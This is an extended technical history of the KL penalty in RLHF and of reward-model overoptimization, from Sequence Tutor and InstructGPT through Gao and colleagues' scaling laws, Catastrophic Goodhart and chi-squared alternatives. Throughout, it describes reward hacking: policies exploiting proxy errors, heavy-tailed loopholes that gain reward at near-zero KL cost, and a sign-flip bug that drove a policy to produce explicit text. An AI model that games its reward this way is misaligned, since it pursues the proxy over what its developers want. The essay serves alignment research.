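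A programming error showed the limits of the penalty even more clearly. A code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, in such a way that training still pulled the policy toward natural language. The labelers' instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. The text was still fluent, which shows that keeping a policy close to natural language can prevent gibberish without preventing the policy from pursuing the wrong goal.

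Their reference list, like the two before it, includes no formal work on Goodhart's law or on proxies. The closest work they cite is a 2018 research agenda on reward modeling, co-written by Tom Everitt of the corrupted-reward paper, and they cite it for its plans for scaling up learning from humans. But they knew the danger well. Two of the eight authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, which later researchers often cite for the idea of reward hacking. The group probably saw no need to cite anything for a problem already so familiar to them.

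### Control theory or proxy theory?

OpenAI's next papers kept the KL penalty but gave fewer reasons for it. Stiennon and colleagues gave two, both of which Ziegler and colleagues had already listed in 2019. The dialogue paper they cite for the penalty is apparently Jaques's of 2019. They dropped the purpose of keeping text coherent, presumably because their labelers were judging whole summaries rather than style alone. They also replaced continuous online label collection with large batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended after finding the online system hard to debug and its labels hard to check.

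By the time of InstructGPT, overoptimization was the only remaining reason given for the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues credit their method to the two earlier OpenAI papers, apply the penalty at every token and cite no theorem for it. Within five years, a term first used to preserve what a network had learned from songs had become mainly a defence against a bad proxy, though the formula had hardly changed. This is still the usual reason for the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, introduces it by warning that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

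Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) also used KL divergence to describe the course of training in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. They explained this with a standard approximation, in which a small change in the policy increases reward in proportion to the size of the change and KL divergence in proportion to its square. They suggested that departures from this pattern might help reveal unexpected behaviour during training. Their theoretical argument for this relationship concerns the geometry of probability distributions and makes no assumption about how the proxy differs from the true reward.

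KL control doesn't make this assumption either, since it has only one reward and no separate true reward that the agent could lower. The results on quantilizers, corrupted rewards and hackability all start from a gap between two rewards. Jaques and colleagues distrusted their reward because of their experience with bad metrics, and KL control happened to suit that concern. Going by the stated reasons, control theory clearly shaped the design choice in *Sequence Tutor*, and the theory of proxies played no part.

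The theory of proxies may have made OpenAI's safety researchers generally wary even though they didn't cite it, and Stiennon and colleagues do say that long-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their work. But the form of the penalty counts against the stronger claim that the theory guided its design. A team working from Taylor's theorem would have had good reason to use a quantilizer's cap, but OpenAI penalized the average log ratio, exactly as Jaques and colleagues had done.

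Citations to work on reward hacking had appeared beside the KL penalty by 2023, four years after OpenAI adopted it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, published that year, describes the KL term as optional. For the term itself, it cites work on regularized reinforcement learning, including the G-learning paper that Jaques and colleagues had built on. For reward hacking, which the term helps to prevent, it cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a 2016 paper by Everitt and Marcus Hutter.

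### The penalty as Bayesian inference

By 2022 the KL penalty was widespread in RLHF, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that its motivation was "not widely understood". Their justification has little to do with bad proxies, because it applies even when the reward is perfect. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on a few that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and consider it a flaw in the objective, because a language model should produce a range of responses in sensible proportions.

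The penalty changes the optimum, and the proof takes only a few lines. For a fixed prompt, define a target distribution

p*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [p*(y) / ρ(y)] + β log Z

Substitute this for r in the penalized reward, r(y) − β log [π(y) / ρ(y)]. The two ρ terms cancel, and averaging over the policy's responses leaves

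expected penalized reward = β log Z − β KL(π, p*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = p*, so the best policy is p*.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. The reference model ρ is the prior, the factor e^(r/β) is the evidence, and p* is the posterior, the updated distribution. (To read the evidence as a probability, the rewards must not be positive. If they have an upper limit, subtracting a constant from all of them achieves this without changing p*.)

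The coefficient β determines how strongly the evidence counts. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and one scores 1 point higher, the optimal policy chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% of the time with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1. When β is small, a modest difference in score can outweigh even a very strong prior. For example, if the reference model produces some strange text once in a billion tries and all other responses have the same score, then with β = 0.1 the strange text only has to score about 2.1 points higher to become as likely as all the others combined.

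The strength of this justification depends on whether variety is valuable for its own sake. Someone who wants ten different story ideas could reward variety directly, and someone who wants the answer to a sum needs only one answer. Some developers have since dropped the penalty when training models to reason. Korbak and colleagues accept that in translation or summarization a user may care only about the best output. They reply that a full distribution can also be used to estimate the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. The need to estimate uncertainty is a good reason to want a distribution, but it does not show that the distribution should stay close to the reference model's.

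Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account appeared five years after *Sequence Tutor*, so it could not have been a reason for adopting the penalty. They say it offers limited guidance on choices such as β and does not yet explain the square-root pattern that Bai and colleagues had measured. The formula for p* does produce the pattern in one simple case. If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy at divergence D gains exactly σ√(2D) in reward. But this result compares the best policies for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues followed policies that were still in training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a set divergence, and that the Bayesian result probably does not hold exactly for training that is only stopped early.

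The formula for the optimal policy is older than the explanation, however. Ziegler and colleagues printed it in 2019 and used it to estimate the most reward a policy could earn at each KL divergence. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point out that the formula was given "without reference or derivation", and then prove it. *Sequence Tutor* also has a version of the formula, for choosing one note at a time.

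Later accounts have tended to omit this history. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, credits Jaques's 2019 paper with proposing to penalize drift from the initial model and Korbak's 2022 paper with the theoretical link to Bayesian inference, as if the theory had followed the practice. But one of the control theory papers that Jaques and colleagues cited in 2017 was *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, which Kappen and colleagues published in 2012.

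## How did OpenAI's overoptimization experiments use Goodhart theory?

In their 2022 study of overoptimization at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues cited a good deal of formal work on proxies, while the papers that introduced the KL penalty to RLHF had cited none. They open with Goodhart's law, use the four kinds of Goodhart effect to discuss their results, and cite Taylor, Everitt, Skalse, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. But they chose their measurements and formulas for other reasons, and used the theory mostly to interpret what they found.

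### A reward model in place of people

Researchers had often seen overoptimization by 2022, but nobody had measured it carefully, because each measurement requires many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a *gold reward model*, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

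They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others, and tracked the gold score. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

The gold model stands in for human judgment but doesn't always match it, as one riddle from the experiments shows. Asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about tornadoes with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, a clear case of overoptimization. Best-of-30,000 picked a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge", the usual answer to the riddle.

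The experiments can't detect errors of this second kind because they treat the gold model as right by definition. In a forum post announcing the paper, Leo Gao wrote that the mismatch between labels and what people really want plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty. The paper's 2023 conference version adds that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues expected the underestimate to get worse as the proxy approached the gold model in size.

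### Curves chosen by fitting

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell along smooth curves. Gao and colleagues described them with two short formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score climbs, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The table below uses made-up coefficients, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

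| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.01 |

In this example, best-of-n has lost its entire gain by 16 nats, about where reinforcement learning reaches its peak. The real experiments also showed this contrast. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to damage it, and it peaked at a higher gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods, so a safe KL limit for one method may be quite wrong for another.

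The researchers chose these formulas by trying several on their data and keeping the ones that worked best, not by deriving them from a theorem. The formula for reinforcement learning is infinitely steep at d = 0, so they thought it probably failed there, but the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The maximum n was 60 times larger, but d grows very slowly with n, so it increased only from about 2.4 to 3.2. The evidence for the other formula is weaker because they chose it after seeing all the data. They then fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and checked them against the rest.

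Theory did have some influence on the choice of d. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" took the square root from Bai and colleagues, whose argument for it does not depend on any flaw in the proxy. When a commenter on leogao's post asked why the paper used KL divergence at all, one of the authors replied that they did so mostly "just because this is what prior works use" to measure optimization, and added that KL divergence puts a hard limit on how much a model's outputs can change. The paper, however, warns that a small, well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

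The coefficient β also fell smoothly as reward models got larger. Larger models could therefore be optimized further before the gold score dropped, and their peak gold score could be predicted from their size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training once on four times as many improved it a lot.

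Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They suggested that Korbak's Bayesian account, which treats RLHF as updating a prior, might explain this because a larger policy may just be a more accurate prior. Here too, they brought in theory after the measurement, and only as a hypothesis.

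### Reading the curves as Goodhart effects

The most precise use of Goodhart theory in the paper is a formula for regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, that both follow bell curves, and that both average zero. Then among responses with proxy score c,

expected gold score = c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

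where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The formula follows from standard facts about bell curves. The best estimate of X from the proxy score is the score multiplied by the covariance of the two and divided by the proxy's variance. Because the noise is independent of X, the covariance is just Var(X), and the proxy's variance is the sum of the two variances.

If the gold score and the noise have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so a response that scores 2 on the proxy has an expected gold score of 1. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, 80% of the gain is real. Gao and colleagues also proved that the formula holds approximately when the gold scores are normally distributed and the noise stays within a small limit, whatever the shape of the noise's distribution.

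The fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. The measured gold scores eventually fell, so noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. Either the noise breaks the assumptions or some other Goodhart effect contributed to the fall. Ruling out this simple and plausible explanation is the theory's clearest contribution to the paper.

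The same assumptions also predict a nearly straight best-of-n curve. When scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of n draws rises by about 1.3 standard deviations for each unit of d, from n = 2 to n = 1,000. The gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of that, so β would be close to zero. In this model, then, the noise can lower α but can't bend the curve.

Gao and colleagues divide the formulas in much the same way. The proxy score also rose roughly linearly with d, and they interpret the gap between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when optimization leads the policy to produce text unlike the reward model's training data. On this reading, the decline in β for larger reward models means that they judge unfamiliar text more reliably. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional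 Goodhart in their data.

This reading works better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at the start of the curve, so comparing it with the slope of the proxy score makes sense. The formula for reinforcement learning has no finite slope at the start, and its α is the gold score at a KL divergence of 1 nat. Measuring the divergence in bits instead would change how α compares with the proxy's slope, but it wouldn't change the policy, its scores, or the amount of noise in the reward model.

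A commenter under leogao's post doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly. One of the authors replied that the part of regressional Goodhart that satisfies the proof's assumptions could be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry". The conference version keeps the regressional discussion and the proof but drops the subsections on the other three effects, which none of the measurements depended on. Gao and colleagues give no reason for the cut, which may have been only to save space.

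Gao and colleagues make less use of the other theoretical papers. In their related work section, they cite Taylor's quantilizers and Everitt's work on corrupted rewards as approaches to reducing overoptimization. They don't mention that best-of-n, which they tested up to n = 60,000, is closely related to the quantilizer. They cite Skalse's hackability paper, which had come out only weeks earlier, in a list of theoretical models of Goodhart's law and reward hacking. They don't use its definition, although a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises is direct evidence that the proxy is hackable. Skalse's theorem shows that harmful policy changes almost always exist. In the experiments, ordinary training found them, though only after a good deal of useful improvement.

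Gao and colleagues compare extremal Goodhart to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a proxy leaves out things that matter, and note that simulations of that model produced very similar curves. They also say that the β term leads to an unbounded loss of utility in the limit of optimization, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem allows. The fitted formulas do fall without bound as d increases, but no experiment can confirm that utility does too.

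The OpenAI researchers also hoped that studying overoptimization empirically could help develop theoretical models of Goodhart's law for neural networks. In the post, leogao suspects that there are deeper theoretical reasons for the formulas.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

InstructGPT's developers had justified the KL penalty as a way to limit overoptimization. Seven months later, Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training policies with different penalty strengths against a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters. At any given KL divergence, penalized and unpenalized policies had the same gold score. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early.

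At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but their gold scores were no higher. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, the researchers set it to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), still discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy, which also slows the drift from the original model. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

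They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses for a training run, such as the learning rate. In the comments under leogao's post, one of the authors wrote that they had seen the same behaviour in other environments, but that some other settings did not produce it, and that they were less confident in this finding than in the rest of the paper. They had judged the match from overlapping curves and had no data on how similar a penalized policy was to one stopped early at the same KL divergence.

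A commenter pointed out that the two policies had to differ because the proxy scored them differently. The author guessed that runs with a strong penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and that "those extra steps do something weird". If the policy learns to exploit flaws in the proxy during those extra steps, the difference might disappear with a good enough reward model.

The result casts real doubt on the KL penalty for the purpose given in InstructGPT, and it came from measurement rather than from a theorem about proxies. But the experiment doesn't show that the penalty is useless. A penalized run settles on its own, whereas early stopping needs someone to decide when to stop, and outside an experiment there is no gold score to guide that decision. The researchers also didn't test whether the penalty preserves variety or fluent text, which is why Jaques and Ziegler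 had used it.

### What retraining the reward model should gain

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of how much a team gains by collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during training. Suppose the team divides a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers a distance of d/k and gains

(d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k))

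Adding up k such rounds gives

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

so the benefit over a single long run is β × d × ln k. With the made-up coefficients from the table, a single run to d = 4 reaches a gold score of 1.01. Four rounds of d = 1 gain 0.6 each, for a total of 2.4. Every doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, about 0.69 × β × d.

Gao and colleagues had to assume for this that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. They also note that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. Otherwise a team could get any gold score by retraining often enough.

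The gain involves β but not α. On their reading of the coefficients, retraining should therefore reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. This makes intuitive sense, because new comparisons train the reward model on the kind of text the policy now produces, but a new reward model trained in the same way may be just as noisy.

Ziegler and colleagues retrained reward models on fresh comparisons in 2019, before the formula existed. Gao and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues for the view that periodic retraining is preferable, but don't mention Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical case for it. A team already retraining its reward model could have used the new formula to choose the number of rounds, if it had first measured β for its own system.

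### Later tests

In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes this pattern as a recurring feature of RLHF training runs and credits the 2022 experiments with formalizing it. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examines methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on the comparisons. Their performance also deteriorated across a range of KL budgets, often before the policy had completed one pass through the training data.

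The cause of the gold score's fall is less settled. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduced the rise and fall in a very simple setting and attributed it to how developers train reward models. In one of their examples, response A has a true reward of 1, and responses B and C have a true reward of 0. The data compare A with B a thousand times, but A with C only once. Under the usual model of human choices, C has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the standard training method fits the data best by scoring C infinitely far above A, and a policy optimized against that score always gives C. They propose shifting the labels toward the model's own predictions as training goes on, so that rare comparisons carry little weight.

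Zhu and colleagues call this the root cause of overoptimization. It can't be the cause in OpenAI's experiments, at least not in this form, because the labels there always followed the gold score, so C could never have beaten A. But real labelers disagree often enough for the problem to matter in practice.

The most recent test concerns the amount of data, where Gao and colleagues had found that their coefficients followed no clean pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) skips the coefficients and models the peak gold score directly. For reward models trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, it fits the largest gain in gold score as

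peak gain = a + b × √(ln M)

where a and b are fitted constants. This implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 is a 500-fold increase, but it raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. The study covers both clean and noisy labels, and two ways of optimizing. One is best-of-n. The other, exponential tilting, reweights the responses in the same way as the best policy under a KL penalty.

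*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also compares gold scores with a bell curve, using 8,192 responses for each of four prompts. The scores depart from the curve systematically, especially at the high and low ends. The proof behind the 2022 noise formula assumes a bell curve, and that assumption is least reliable for the highest-scoring responses, which are the ones heavy optimization selects. The formula may still be a fair guide to light optimization.

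Gao and colleagues also could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, because for best-of-n they bent slightly below a straight line. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) predicts the best score among a large number of draws from a much smaller sample. The best of many draws depends almost entirely on the top of the score distribution, so the method fits a bell curve to that part alone and extrapolates. It can forecast how far best-of-n will raise the proxy score, but not whether the gold score will also rise.

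## Did later theorems change how the KL penalty is used?

In 2024, two groups published theorems that identified problems with the KL penalty. In 2025, many teams that train models to reason stopped using it. The theorems came early enough that they could have influenced these teams, but the reasons the teams gave had little to do with the theorems.

### How a policy can get around the penalty

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how common very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. A bell curve is *light-tailed* because extreme values become rare very quickly.

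Suppose the reference model's responses score above t with probability 1/t². About one response in a trillion then scores above a million. Now take a policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 to the average proxy reward, and the KL divergence is only

0.00001 × ln(0.00001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.99999 × ln(0.99999) ≈ 0.00016 − 0.00001 = 0.00015 nats

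If the scores had followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, no policy could have gained more than about 0.017 at that divergence. The true reward barely moves, because 99,999 responses in 100,000 are the same as before. (This assumes that the true reward is light-tailed, so the few strange responses can't be fantastically good or bad.)

A higher threshold gives even more reward per nat of KL divergence. Producing a response that scores above a billion once in a million tries adds at least 1,000 to the average reward and about 0.00003 nats to the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

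A larger β doesn't help. Even with β = 1,000, the penalty for the first policy above is 0.15, against a gain of 10. Korbak's formula for the best penalized policy also fails, because it divides by the reference model's average of e^(r/β), which is infinite at every β for a heavy-tailed reward.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β shrinks toward zero. This is because the best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(proxy/β), which equals e^(true/β) × e^(error/β). Since the true reward and the error are independent, the first factor raises the true reward whatever the second does.

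Neither result gives a developer a reason to strengthen the penalty. A stronger penalty does not rule out reward hacking when the reward errors are heavy-tailed, and a weaker one eventually does better when the errors are light-tailed and independent.

### The tails of real reward models

To see whether this matters in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores, and Starling's scores for the Llama text, looked close to a bell curve. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to interpret, but the evidence overall leaned toward light tails.

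Sampling rarely turns up the most extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences with very high Starling scores. The best one scored only a couple of points above ordinary text, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, whereas the loophole requires a large gain in reward for a small divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out others that are easier to exploit.

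These measurements are of the reward, but the theorem depends on the error in the reward. A light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely, because the true utility would have to cancel out a heavy-tailed error at the extremes.

But Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall under optimization, which shouldn't happen if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. In their example, the true reward follows a bell curve, and the proxy is perfectly accurate except on middling responses, where it has large errors in both directions. The highest proxy scores then all belong to middling responses, so selecting for them doesn't raise the true reward, even though no tail is heavy and the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works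 as well as it does.

They are also fairly cautious about how likely the catastrophic case is. The loophole policies are one of many families of high-scoring policies, and which one training reaches depends on how it proceeds. They think the reward and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing. Ordinary training also seems unlikely to discover a response that the policy samples once in a trillion tries.

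They worry more about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed level, as Ziegler's controller does. Once the policy reaches that level, it can still raise the proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and offsetting the added divergence by letting its other responses get worse. When the exploits already supply most of the reward, that loss of quality barely lowers the proxy reward.

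The simplest remedy in the paper is to cap the reward, which makes heavy tails impossible. This causes problems when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Charging more for rare responses

The other group kept the penalty but proposed a different measure of distance. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) began *Correlated Proxies* by objecting that Skalse's definition of hackability covers nearly every proxy and so can't be used to separate reasonable proxies from useless ones.

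In their alternative, a reward counts as a proxy if its scores correlate with the true reward across the reference model's responses. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference model, and a proxy is hackable if maximizing it leads to reward hacking. The proxy in the earlier example with responses A, B and C is hackable in Skalse's sense but not in Laidlaw's, because the policy that maximizes it always gives A, the best response.

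Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference model, in standard deviations of its scores, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The new quantity, the *chi-squared (χ²) divergence*, is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, minus 1, averaged over the policy's responses. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy has gained 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must have gained at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations.

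KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A response that has become ten million times as likely counts as 16 in KL but as ten million in χ². The table compares the two measures on policies from earlier examples.

| Change from the reference model | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two responses, from 50/50 to 90/10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| A quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 |
| A disastrous reply, from one in a billion to one in a hundred | 0.15 | 100,000 |

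The policy with the disastrous reply looks the safest of the three by KL divergence but is by far the most extreme by χ². Similarly, in the heavy-tailed example, the policy that gained 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats has a χ² of about 100. Raising the threshold from a million to a billion while keeping the gain at 10 cuts the KL divergence to 0.0000002 nats but leaves χ² at about 100.

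Unlike the earlier results, this theorem also gives a value for the strength of the penalty. The coefficient should be √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy's scores, so a proxy that correlates better with the true reward needs a weaker penalty. A developer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know r, though a set of careful human ratings might give an estimate. In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tried multipliers from 1 down to 0.0001 and reported the best result. A multiplier of 0.01 would imply a correlation of 0.99995, so most of that range is far below what the theorem would recommend for a realistic proxy.

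The experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, with five runs for each method. The reference model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the ordinary KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the χ² penalty to 16.94. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27), so the evidence that χ² is better for chatbots is weak.

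The stronger results came from tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalizing changes in individual doses gave no improvement over the base policy. Penalizing changes in how often the patient reached each state and received each dose, measured by χ² divergence, cut the loss by about a third. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two approaches are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train agents over long conversations and tool use.

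### Who took up the theorems?

A theorem clearly shaped Laidlaw's own method, since the divergence and the coefficient both come from the proof. Influence on other people's designs is harder to find.

The most promising candidate is a bounded reward, the remedy that Kwa and colleagues had suggested. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each response's score with that of a response from the reference model and pass the difference through the usual preference formula:

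reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

The result always lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest when the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts, and then levels off. A response that scores 5 points above the reference gets 0.993, so widening the gap to 50 points would add almost nothing.

In their main experiment, they trained a model with 2 billion parameters and had another language model compare its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. Adjusted for length, the model won 0.1% of comparisons after training on the raw scores and 70.8% after training on the bounded reward. Clipping each score to within one standard deviation of the running average didn't work at all, presumably because the average can rise as the model learns to exploit the reward. In a separate test, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and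 improved the win rate, much as InstructGPT's developers would have expected.

Fu and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* among related work, as a paper showing that KL regularization can fail, but they give other reasons for bounding the reward. Very large rewards destabilize the *critic*, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward, and they saw most of the hacking at high scores. They support the first reason with a small theorem of their own, which shows a limit on how much the total reward can vary. The bound also helped less with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that has no critic and scores each response against a group of responses to the same prompt. They take this as support for their explanation, but it is only weak evidence against an explanation based on tails, because GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores, which already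 limits the influence of any one extreme score.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that can replace the KL penalty altogether. A theorem did motivate this method, but Ackermann and colleagues proved it themselves. If similar responses have similar true rewards, a proxy that gives two similar responses very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy reward, where a small change makes the score drop sharply, is therefore probably exploiting an error. Training can steer away from sharp peaks by subtracting from the training objective a term proportional to the squared size of the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction each update moves the policy.

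The proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, with the policy as a bell curve around one of them, which is not how a language model works. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to support their method for language models. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on general instructions, it beat a set of reference answers 44% of the time with no regularization, 53% with a KL penalty and 59% with their method. They cite Gao and colleagues for evidence that the KL penalty may not improve performance, but don't cite Kwa, Laidlaw or Skalse. Their theorem doesn't involve the tails of the error or its correlation with the true reward.

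Other recent replacements have different origins. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, borrow from work on certifying that small disturbances can't change a classifier's answer. They give less weight to a response if a slight change in the reward model would switch training from encouraging it to discouraging it. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, object that KL divergence doesn't account for meaning. Switching from "cat" to "kitten" changes the meaning less than switching from "cat" to "table", so they use a distance that reflects this.

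All of these experiments used fairly small models, and the papers don't report any use in a released one. In Ackermann and colleagues' survey of large-model developers, none had switched to χ². The developers either kept the ordinary KL penalty, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, or used no penalty, as with GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3.

### Dropping the penalty

The penalty became less common for a different reason, a change in the reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A *verifiable reward* like this comes from a rule, such as whether the final answer matches the known one, rather than from a reward model. Many groups tried to reproduce the result in the open, usually starting from GRPO, whose standard form includes a KL penalty. By May, the survey *100 Days After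 DeepSeek-R1* (2025) listed six projects that had removed the penalty and two that had kept it.

The recipe that others copied most openly was *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, which drops the KL penalty. It briefly argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the original, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move a long way, so the restriction is "not necessary". This argument is incomplete, because a penalty has the most effect on a policy that would otherwise drift far, and whether to allow the drift depends on whether it does any good. *DAPO* reports how five other changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest, from 30% to 50%, but it doesn't compare results with and without the KL penalty.

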